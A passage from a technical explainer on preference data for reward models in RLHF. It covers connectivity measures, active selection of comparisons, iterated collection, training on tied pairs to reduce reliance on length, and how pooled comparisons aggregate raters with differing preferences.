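A real reward model has thousands of features, so a developer needs some way to find out which questions are missing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure called connectivity. The simplest case is a fixed set of m items, each with its own score and no shared features. Draw each item as a point, and join two points by a line whose weight is the share of all comparisons that involve that pair. Then

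connectivity λ = m × second-smallest eigenvalue of L.

L is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each item's total weight on the diagonal and, in each other cell, minus the weight of the line joining that pair of items. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, the Fiedler value, is zero when the graph has separate pieces with no lines between them.

For four responses, A to D, λ is 2.67 if annotators compare all six pairs equally often and 0.78 if they compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D. If they compare only A with B and C with D, λ is zero, because raising the scores of A and B by the same amount doesn't change the score difference within either compared pair.

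The general definition covers models with shared features. Let f and g be any two scoring rules that the reward model could learn. Then λ is the smallest possible value of

(average of (f's margin − g's margin)² over the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt).

Low connectivity means two rules can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the test responses. For a linear reward model, connectivity depends only on how the features vary in the two sets of responses. Suppose accuracy and length vary independently in the test responses, each with a variance of 1. Training data containing only the original pair have a connectivity of 0, however many people judge it. If 1% of the comparisons are the opposing pair, connectivity is 0.02, and if half are, it is 1. With 4,000 features that all vary independently in the test responses, connectivity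 stays at 0 until the data contain at least 4,000 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of test pairs the model ranks correctly satisfies

accuracy ≥ P(|true margin| ≥ k) − D × complexity / (k² × λ)

for every k above zero. D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The argument behind the bound is short. A model ranks a pair correctly if its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. Dividing the training error by λ limits the average squared error on test pairs, and that in turn limits how many pairs can have an error of k or more.

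To see the effect of λ, suppose 90% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 0.5 and D × complexity is 0.01. With λ at 1, the bound guarantees 86% accuracy. With λ at 0.1, it guarantees only 50%, no better than guessing. The proof assumes the true scores are bounded and the model can represent them.

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity was low when nearly all of them were very bad or nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity helped when the true margins were large and made no difference when they were small.

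### Four datasets, one test

Pukdee and colleagues also applied the measure to real data. They trained four linear reward heads, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested each head on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, using labels from a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test (units of 0.0001) | Average learned margin | Accuracy |
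|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two datasets with low connectivity, gave the least accurate reward models. Both emphasise safety. Margins alone don't explain this result, since SHP has the smallest margins and still gave a more accurate model than either. Connectivity alone doesn't explain the full ranking either. SHP has the highest connectivity but came second to UltraFeedback, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to UltraFeedback's larger margins. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but did no better, although the difference in accuracy between them is small enough to be chance.

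There are other reasons for caution. The bound concerns true margins, which nobody can observe, while the table gives the margins that the models learned. The datasets also differ in who supplied the labels, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may have benefited from matching labelling standards as well as from coverage. The measured connectivity values are also odd. UltraFeedback's connectivity to a test drawn from UltraFeedback would be 1 with unlimited data, but the measured value is below 0.001. Connectivity depends on the worst-covered combination of features, and a sample of 10,000 pairs will cover some combination of the thousands of features very thinly. That may be why SHP appears to cover UltraFeedback better than UltraFeedback covers itself.

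Connectivity is therefore more useful as a warning than as a ranking. A more flexible model can only have lower connectivity than a linear one on the same features, so a developer can start with the linear calculation, which takes little compute. Pukdee and colleagues consider it an open question how to raise connectivity in practice.

### Choosing the next comparison

Active querying addresses the same problem one batch at a time. The developer trains a reward model on the comparisons collected so far, ranks a pool of unlabelled pairs by how useful their labels would be, sends the top-ranked pairs to annotators and retrains.

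The simplest ranking puts pairs with odds closest to 50% first. In the worked example this finds the opposing pair, but two identical responses also have even odds, and comparing them would be a waste of time. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend a rule from the classical design of experiments called D-optimality, which also takes account of how much the responses differ. It chooses the comparisons that most reduce the overall spread of the posterior, as measured by the determinant of its covariance matrix. Under the Laplace approximation, one new pair divides that determinant by 1 + s, where

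s = p(1 − p) × variance of the margin.

Here p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The table applies the formula to five candidate pairs after the first comparison in the worked example.

| First response relative to the second | p | Variance of the margin | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| One unit longer | 58% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| One unit more accurate and one unit longer | 66% | 1.38 | 0.31 |
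| One unit more accurate and one unit shorter | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| One unit more accurate and two units shorter | 42% | 4.85 | 1.18 |

Among pairs that differ by at most one unit in each feature, the opposing pair is the most informative. A larger contrast is even more informative, unless the result is obvious in advance. Shen and colleagues compare that case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

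One study tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a gold reward model as the annotator. Two versions of D-optimality gave the most accurate rankings of new responses for a given number of labels, and their results varied least between runs. Both did better still with small batches and frequent retraining, which took only minutes because the reward model was a small network on fixed text features. The method needs those features to be informative, because it can't select comparisons to test a difference that the features don't capture.

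Another rule measures the expected information gain from a label:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions,

where the averages are over reward functions drawn from the posterior. Entropy is highest, at one bit, for a prediction of 50%. For identical responses every reward function predicts 50%, so the two terms cancel. For the opposing pair, some reward functions strongly favour accuracy and others length, so the average prediction is 50% but the individual ones are more confident. The gain is about 0.22 bits, compared with 0.16 for asking about the original pair again.

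Zhou and Biyik compared this rule with two others in their robotics tasks, using their subspace method and the same four alternatives as before. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five methods.

A poor rule for choosing comparisons can work worse than choosing them at random, as early work found. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. They chose the clips on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this gave worse results than random selection. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested instead estimating how valuable the information from each label would be.

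Developers can choose annotators in the same way. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods that rank each combination of pair and annotator by how much information it should provide.

### Informative pairs or clear ones

The largest recent test of active querying supports choosing a different kind of pair. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each UltraFeedback prompt, used various rules to select two of the answers, and asked a large language model to judge them. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, a policy of the same size with DPO. The table shows gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

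| Rule | Pair selected for each prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two answers that may each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaQwen | Always a large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | One answer likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
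| DeltaUCB | The largest gap in quality that is plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Selecting for uncertainty improved the reward model over random selection by just under the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. DTS did worse than random selection on both measures. It found good answers, but a comparison between two good answers provides a weak signal. Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, to select pairs with large gaps in quality, and these did well on both measures.

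This seems to contradict the advice to avoid comparisons whose outcome is predictable. One possible reason is that when two answers are about equally good, the judge's choice may be close to random, and the reward model learns from it anyway. DeltaUCB also allows for uncertainty, so it does not simply select pairs whose outcome the model can already predict.

But comparing responses that differ greatly in quality can leave it unclear how much each feature contributed to the preference. In the worked example, the original pair has a larger predicted gap than the opposing one, so a rule based on predicted gaps alone would select the original pair again. In the extreme case of DeltaQwen, the larger model's response always wins, so a reward model can fit the data by recognising that model's style. This may be why DeltaQwen's policies did best of all while its reward models did far worse than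 those trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of diversity in the data. Their benchmarks measure overall performance, so it's unclear whether DRTS and DeltaUCB reduced any reliance on length.

The reduction in comparisons also differs between policies and reward models. With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons were enough to train a better policy than 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the main claim of equal results with a sixth of the data. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection. The rules reduce only the labelling, since generating 30 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute.

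### Collecting again as the policy changes

Connectivity is relative to a set of test responses, and training a policy changes which responses matter. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour throughout training. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

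*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes how developers run this loop for language models. They train a reward model on all the comparisons so far, train the policy against it, sample pairs of responses from the new policy, and add annotators' judgements of those pairs to the data.

In the worked example, a policy trained on the first comparison writes longer and longer responses. Suppose an annotator then compares two of them, equally accurate but ten units apart in length, and chooses the shorter. Adding this comparison to the first changes the reward model's weights from 0.34 each to 0.45 for accuracy and −0.26 for length. The long responses have exposed the error, but the new reward model favours shorter responses, so the next policy may write responses that are too short. The correction also requires the policy's responses to differ in length. *General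 Exploratory Bonus* makes a similar criticism of the usual procedure, which relies on the policy's own randomness to produce useful pairs.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation across four rounds of training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. They trained reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters on these labels, then used them to train a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

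Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. By the fourth round the pooled data were four times as large, so part of the advantage may come from quantity. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even though the reward model had improved.

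### Curation on a large scale

Developers can also search existing data for comparisons missing from their own. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained their main reward models on a curated 26 million.

They began with eight rounds of error correction, which produced about a million pairs. In each round, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had carefully checked. For each checked pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each one it got right, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct choice, so they retrieved fewer pairs when the model was more confident. Several language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar examples with human labels.

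An automatic filter checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair needed no relabelling if the reward model's ranking matched the existing label. A label that wrongly favoured a longer response could pass this check if the reward model had the same bias, although a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided some protection.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% on RM-Bench's easy pairs and 86.5% on its hard ones, where style favours the worse response. Its predecessor of the same size had scored 70.5% and 49.3%. The new data improved accuracy on both kinds of pair, whereas the regularisation penalty that Hong and colleagues tested had raised it on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones.

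This result depended on more than the amount of data. In an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. But training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of pairs, because the curation also improved the labels. In tests of the first round, relabelling by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools. None of these tests compared pairs retrieved because of the model's errors with pairs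 retrieved at random.

The same 26 million pairs also helped small models much less. After training on them, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% on RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 54.8% on the hard ones, so it still relied heavily on style. The same training had largely removed that reliance from the 8-billion-parameter model.

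## The view that models should be trained on ties

A comparison records which response won, so it can teach a reward model that some difference between the two responses matters, but not that a particular difference is irrelevant. The original comparison in the worked example fits weights that penalise length as well as weights that reward it. A tie, in which annotators judge two responses equally good, constrains the weights more. If the two are equally accurate and one is longer, a model that scores them equally must have a length weight of exactly zero.

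Developers usually discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Llama 3 team, who dropped pairs of similar responses before running DPO. Supporters of training on ties would keep these pairs as ordinary comparisons with balanced labels, either by recording a win in each direction or by picking the winner with a coin flip. Neither method changes the loss function.

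### How incidental features gain weight

The theory comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They divide the features of a response into relevant and incidental ones, and assume that changing only the incidental ones would not change anyone's preference. They then study the weights DPO gives each kind when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The results also hold for an explicit reward model, and the formulas here are for an explicit model.

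As before, Δ is the winner's features minus the loser's, and the margin m is wᵀΔ. The slope of the loss on one comparison is −(1 − σ(m))Δ. When m is small, 1 − σ(m) is close to 1/2 − m/4, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. Averaging over the data gives

average slope ≈ −μ/2 + Sw/4,

where μ is the average of Δ and S is the average of ΔΔᵀ. At the best weights the slope is zero, so

w = 2S⁻¹μ.

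With only accuracy and length, write a for the winner's lead in accuracy and l for its lead in length. The solution for length is then

length weight = 2 × [avg(a²) × avg(l) − avg(al) × avg(a)] / [avg(a²) × avg(l²) − avg(al)²].

Length can gain weight through either of the two terms in the numerator. The table shows their effects when avg(a²) and avg(l²) are both 1 and winners average 0.2 higher than losers in accuracy.

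| Winners' average lead in length, avg(l) | Average product of the two leads, avg(al) | Accuracy weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, length gains weight because winners tend to be longer. In the second, winners are no longer than losers on average, but the longer response in a pair is usually the more accurate one. Rewarding accuracy alone would therefore predict longer winners, so the model penalises length to fit the data. This correlation between length and accuracy can thus produce a penalty on length even though nobody expressed a dislike of it. In the last row, the two effects cancel.

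Moya and colleagues prove that if either effect is present, incidental features get some weight except in a vanishingly small share of possible cases, where the effects cancel exactly. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so the result does not depend on a shortage of comparisons.

However, one important cancelling case is when annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, using only relevant features that the reward model also has. Enough data will then recover the true weights, including a weight of zero on length. The theorem therefore matters most when any of these conditions fails. For example, most real reward models probably capture accuracy only imperfectly, so length carries extra information about which response is better.

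Even when the weight on length would eventually vanish, training may stop before it does. If the weights start at zero, the first step changes each one in proportion to μ, so any feature that is higher on average in winners gains weight immediately. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, annotators used only the relevant features. The incidental weights rose early in training and then gradually fell, but they ended above the predicted level.

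### What a tie adds

Consider a tie between two responses that differ by d units of length and in nothing else. The margin between them is m = w2 × d. If the developer records a win in each direction, the tie contributes

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

to the loss. This is lowest when m is zero, and its slope with respect to w2 is d × tanh(m/2). The accuracy weight does not appear, so the tie has no direct effect on it.

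Two opposite labels on the same pair push the model towards scoring both responses equally, because the loss has a larger gradient for the label the model gets wrong. If the model scores the longer response higher by 1, the label that agrees pushes this margin up with a strength of 0.27, and the label that disagrees pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The two labels cancel only when the scores are equal.

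The table adds ties to the worked example's single comparison. The last column gives the margin of one response over another that is one unit less accurate and two units longer. The original model ranks these two responses in the wrong order.

| Added to the original comparison | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Margin of the more accurate, shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
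| One tie, one unit apart in length | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Ten ties, one unit apart in length | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| One tie, five units apart in length | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Ten comparisons won by a response one unit more accurate and one unit shorter | 1.40 | −0.73 | 2.85 |

As the length weight falls, the accuracy weight rises slightly towards 0.40, the value it has when the designer sets the length weight to zero. With that many ties, the model attributes the original choice almost entirely to accuracy.

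The last row uses the opposing comparisons that the previous section recommended. One of them was enough to bring the length weight to zero, but ten push it well below zero, so the model now penalises length. Ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero. But they contain no information about what makes a response good, which is why the accuracy weight grows so much more in the last row. A dataset of only ties would leave every weight at zero.

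Moya and colleagues also calculate how quickly the incidental weights shrink. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the data, and let v be the average squared incidental difference in ties divided by that in ordinary comparisons. In the simplest case, the fraction of the incidental weight that remains is at most

α / (α + (1 − α)v).

If v is 5 and ties make up 30% of the data, at most 32% of the weight remains. Simulations with linear models followed this formula closely. With several incidental features, the proof needs a further condition to exclude sets of ties that would strengthen the pull on the incidental weights in other ways.

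### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested training on ties with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not affect quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary comparisons, and in the tie conditions they added enough ties to make up 30% of the enlarged dataset.

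Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality, with the winner chosen at random. In an informative tie, one hotel had the most attractive incidental features and the other had the least attractive. In an uninformative tie, these features varied with quality as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 pairs per test.

| Training data | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
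|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 percentage points when the correlations were reversed, without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. In a separate series of runs, the first ties added helped most. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64% without ties to about 75% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86% when they made up 50%. Ties also improved a small neural network that had not improved with more ordinary comparisons.

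The results don't entirely fit the theory, though. When the correlations were removed, uninformative ties did almost as well as informative ones, and the one-point difference could easily be chance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from adding any pairs with random labels, which discourages large margins in general. The informative ties also gave better results with reversed correlations than with none. If ties only weakened the model's reliance on incidental features, accuracy with no correlation should fall between the other two figures. Learning to use these features backwards would improve accuracy on the reversed test, but it would also reduce accuracy on familiar pairs, which didn't happen. The test with the correlations removed is probably the safer measure, and it showed a gain of 9 points.

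### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties help much more than others. In the worked example, one tie with a five-unit difference in length helped more than ten ties with a one-unit difference each. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to get the same benefit from fewer ties.

They train a model on the ordinary comparisons alone and then estimate how much each candidate tie would reduce its reliance on incidental features. For a small change, the reduction is proportional to

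tanh(m/2) × alignment,

where m is the model's margin between the two tied responses. If the model is already indifferent between them, m is zero and training on the tie changes nothing. The alignment term measures whether the tie pushes the weights in a direction that reduces the reliance, once the model has readjusted to the ordinary comparisons. It can have the wrong sign, in which case the tie makes the problem worse.

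Calculating the alignment requires knowing the incidental features and the curvature of the loss, whereas calculating the margin requires only scoring the two responses. So the practical rule is to choose the ties with the largest absolute margins. The paper proves that no other rule based on margins alone does better on average if the incidental differences in the ties are normally distributed, with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary data. Under that condition, the expected reduction for a tie with margin m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1.

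Choosing tied pairs on which the model confidently prefers one response is close to the opposite of the simplest rule for active querying, which selects pairs on which the model is undecided. That rule finds pairs worth labelling when nobody yet knows which response is better. Annotators have already agreed that tied responses are equal, so any confident preference between them is an error.

In simulations, linear models trained without ties were 71.0% accurate on data with the correlations removed. Accuracy rose to 77.1% with 100 randomly chosen ties and to 80.2% with the 100 largest-margin ties. Random selection needed 300 ties to do as well. Training on all 500 ties lowered accuracy on familiar data from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the incidental features helped predict the winner in that data.

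Moya and colleagues also tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a revised hotel task and a safety task. In the safety task, the better response was always the safe one. They added blue diamond emojis to both responses, usually more to the safe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. With the correlations reversed and 500 ties, the largest-margin rule reached 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on safety, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random selection.

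The tied responses in these tests were equal by construction, so the tests could not reveal a possible weakness of the rule. If annotators wrongly call two responses equal, a large margin might mean that the reward model has correctly scored the better one higher. The rule would then favour mislabelled ties, so a developer who used it on human judgements would need to check the selected pairs carefully.

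### Earlier methods with a similar aim

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties in 1967. Their version assumes that judges cannot perceive differences smaller than some threshold t. If m is response A's reward minus response B's, A beats B with probability σ(m − t), B beats A with probability σ(−m − t), and otherwise they tie. Davidson's 1970 version makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

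Chen and colleagues put both versions into DPO, with settings under which two equally good responses tie half the time. At that setting, Davidson's formulas simplify to

P(A wins) = σ(m/2)² and P(tie) = 2 × σ(m/2) × σ(−m/2).

Apart from a constant, the resulting loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the margins halved, each win counted twice, and each tie counted once in each direction. Training on balanced labels therefore has much the same effect as using a likelihood designed for ties.

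Chen and colleagues also added close pairs to ordinary DPO for translation, where an automatic metric judged quality, and for summaries of Reddit posts. They always labelled the slightly better response as the winner. Performance fell at nearly every KL distance from the starting policy, while the tie-aware versions of DPO could use such pairs without this loss. This shows that developers had a reason to discard close pairs when their only option was to name a winner. It does not test tie training, because the labels were not balanced. For the summaries, Chen and colleagues also chose the pairs with the smallest margins under a DPO-trained model, which Selective Tie Learning would rank last.

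The close pairs also kept the policy nearer to its starting point. This is because when people are evenly split between two responses, the ideal DPO policy keeps the relative probability that the original policy gave them. Ties can therefore stop DPO from adding a preference for length, but they can't remove one that the original policy already had. The formula for an explicit reward model includes no such starting preference, so ties push the model's margins towards zero.

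Robust reward modelling (RRM), introduced in 2025, more closely resembles tie training. Moya and colleagues describe it as adding neutral pairs with soft labels to a reward model's training data. A soft label of 50% is mathematically the same as recording both outcomes at half weight. Their own contribution is mainly to explain why such pairs work and to show that DPO can use them unchanged. Kim and colleagues' counterfactual augmentation, also from 2025, builds similar pairs for length alone.

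A developer can also rewrite responses to find out which comparisons to trust. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to change the formatting, wordiness or tone of a chosen response while keeping its content, then measures how far the margin moves and whether the preference flips. Comparisons that depend heavily on these surface features get less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss, down to a tenth of their normal weight.

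With a 4-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% and barely changed accuracy on the easy ones (91.3% to 91.1%). With 8 billion parameters, accuracy on hard pairs rose less, from 49.8% to 54.4%. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts they were trying to detect.

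Reducing the influence of a comparison is a weaker correction than adding a tie. In the worked example, if the method shortens the chosen response by one unit, the comparison counts for less and both weights fall from 0.34 to 0.27, so length still gets as much credit as accuracy. To lower length's share, the method needs other comparisons in which length matters less. If people judge a rewritten response to be as good as the original, adding the pair to the data as a tie would lower the length weight directly.

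### Judging whether responses are equal

Tie training depends on someone deciding that two responses are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that exact equality is hard to verify, but argue that the difference in quality only needs to be small compared with the incidental differences. In a simulation where the tied pairs differed slightly in their relevant features, ties still removed most of the weight on incidental features. The hotel ties were also only approximate.

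Proponents suggest several ways to make ties. If developers know which incidental feature is causing trouble, they can change it directly. If they only suspect some features, such as formatting or style, they can rewrite responses to vary each one. They can also pair responses written for other prompts, which may be about equally useless as answers to this one but differ in many ways. Finally, they can use pairs that annotators judge to be about the same. These ties could reduce the model's reliance on features that nobody has thought of, if the responses happen to differ in them. But building good ties automatically is still an unsolved problem, and in the hotel and emoji experiments the researchers had designed the incidental features themselves.

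Annotators who answer "about the same" may also mean that they could not tell which response was better. Rao and Kupper's threshold describes this case. If annotators can't distinguish a correct proof from a subtly flawed one, they may call the two a tie, and balanced labels would then train the reward model to ignore correctness. In the worked example, ten such mistaken ties between responses one unit apart in accuracy would leave accuracy with a weight of 0.06 and length with 0.39. Developers would have to distinguish "equally good" from "can't tell", which a single "tie" button does not do.

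Another objection is that anyone who can identify near-equal responses could look more closely, decide which is slightly better and train on that preference. If the better response were longer only half the time, these comparisons would weaken the link between length and winning, as ties do, and would also provide a little information about quality. Supporters of tie training reply that this extra information disappears as the responses approach equal quality, while picking a winner gets harder. They also expect incidental features to influence a judge most when the responses differ little in other ways.

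If each tied pair gets only one label, a slight annotator bias toward length can undo the benefit of adding ties. Suppose the worked example gains ten pairs whose responses are equally accurate but differ in length by one unit. If the annotator picks the longer response five times, the length weight falls from 0.34 to 0.11. If a slight preference for length raises that to six times, the weight rises to 0.38, which is worse than adding no pairs. Balanced labels avoid this problem because the annotator never picks a winner.

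Ties don't protect against bias in how annotators judge equality. Suppose an annotator treats an extra unit of length as worth 0.2 units of accuracy. They will call two responses equal when one is a unit longer but 0.2 units less accurate. With many such ties, the weights settle at about 0.43 for accuracy and 0.09 for length, so the reward model makes the same trade-off as the annotator. This is still a large improvement on the original model's equal weights. To reduce the length weight further, the developer would need a more careful judge, such as an annotator with more time or better tools.

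## The view that one score per response is the wrong thing to learn

A more careful judge can correct mistakes but can't resolve differences in what readers want. One reader may want a long answer and another a short one, and the same reader may want different things on different days. All the remedies so far, including deferral to a stronger judge, aim to learn a single score per response that holds for everyone. Critics argue that such a score implies a general preference even where none exists, however good the comparisons used to train the reward model are.

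### What a 60–40 split leaves out

Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally accurate, but A is one unit longer. Of 100 raters, 60 value A one point more than B, while the other 40, who read on their phones, value B five points more than A. A's average lead is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 points, so B is better on average. If each rater picks the response they prefer, A gets 60 choices and B gets 40, whether the 40 prefer B by five points or by one. From these choices, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of log(60/40), or 0.41.

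The pooled score also overgeneralises. A model with a single weight on length learns a weight of 0.41 per unit, so it scores a response that is ten units longer 4.1 points higher and predicts that 98% of people would choose it. But 40% of the raters dislike extra length, and they probably dislike ten extra units even more than one.

Raters who sometimes choose the response they like less reveal a little about how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater picks A with probability σ(κ × A's lead in points), where a higher κ means more consistent choices. With κ = 1, A wins only 44% of the time, so B correctly gets the higher pooled score, but with κ = 2, A wins 53% of the time and gets the higher score instead. More consistent raters make the pooled ranking worse in this example, which fits Skalse and colleagues' finding that noisy choices can be more informative than perfect ones.

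Asking each person the same question several times would help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study a method that needs only a count of wins. If A wins W of a person's d comparisons, that person's estimated preference for A is

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / κ, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H_0 = 0.

The developer then averages these estimates over people. With κ = 2, the average in the example switches from A to B, the correct choice, at eight comparisons per rater. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the difference in average value, and that no method can improve on this rate. But even a few repeats are hard to get. Aiyer and Shao note that an early LMArena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The method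 also assumes that each answer is an independent draw, but a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it.

### Counting wins instead of measuring value

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes such cases as hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and what they needed the answer for. The paper proves that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a separate score for each response, so the result comes from pooling comparisons across contexts rather than from sparse data.

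*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that ranking responses by their best-fitting scores produces the same order as ranking them by win rate. At those scores, the slope of the loss is zero for every response, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate.

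The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two responses, but with three it depends on what else annotators compared. Suppose we add a response C that is a slightly worse copy of B, so that everyone prefers B to C. The 60 raters then rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
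| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now scores higher than A, although nobody's preference between the two has changed. If C had been a slightly worse copy of A, A would have a Borda count of 80% and B 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which answer the language model paraphrased. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

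The ranking also depends on how developers store the votes. Many reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues identify this with another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the table, A wins both of its contests, so majority labels put A first, while the individual votes put B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to the value of every response. The ranking can fail to match average value when context matters much more for some responses than for others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.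 The reward model therefore learns to score that information low, which helps the majority slightly but hurts the minority a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

The loss can be large in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as that of a "mythical user" and ask how well a policy trained for this user serves the real ones. They put every person's values between 0 and 1. With κ = 5 and one comparison per person, their bound implies that no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average value. When κ is large, RLHF's guarantee is at most about half as good as the best possible one, and it can be far worse when a KL limit also applies. Nash learning from human feedback achieves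 the best possible guarantee. Instead of using scores, it looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. These results are for the worst-case population, so they don't show how much ordinary users lose.

### Learning a spread as well as an average

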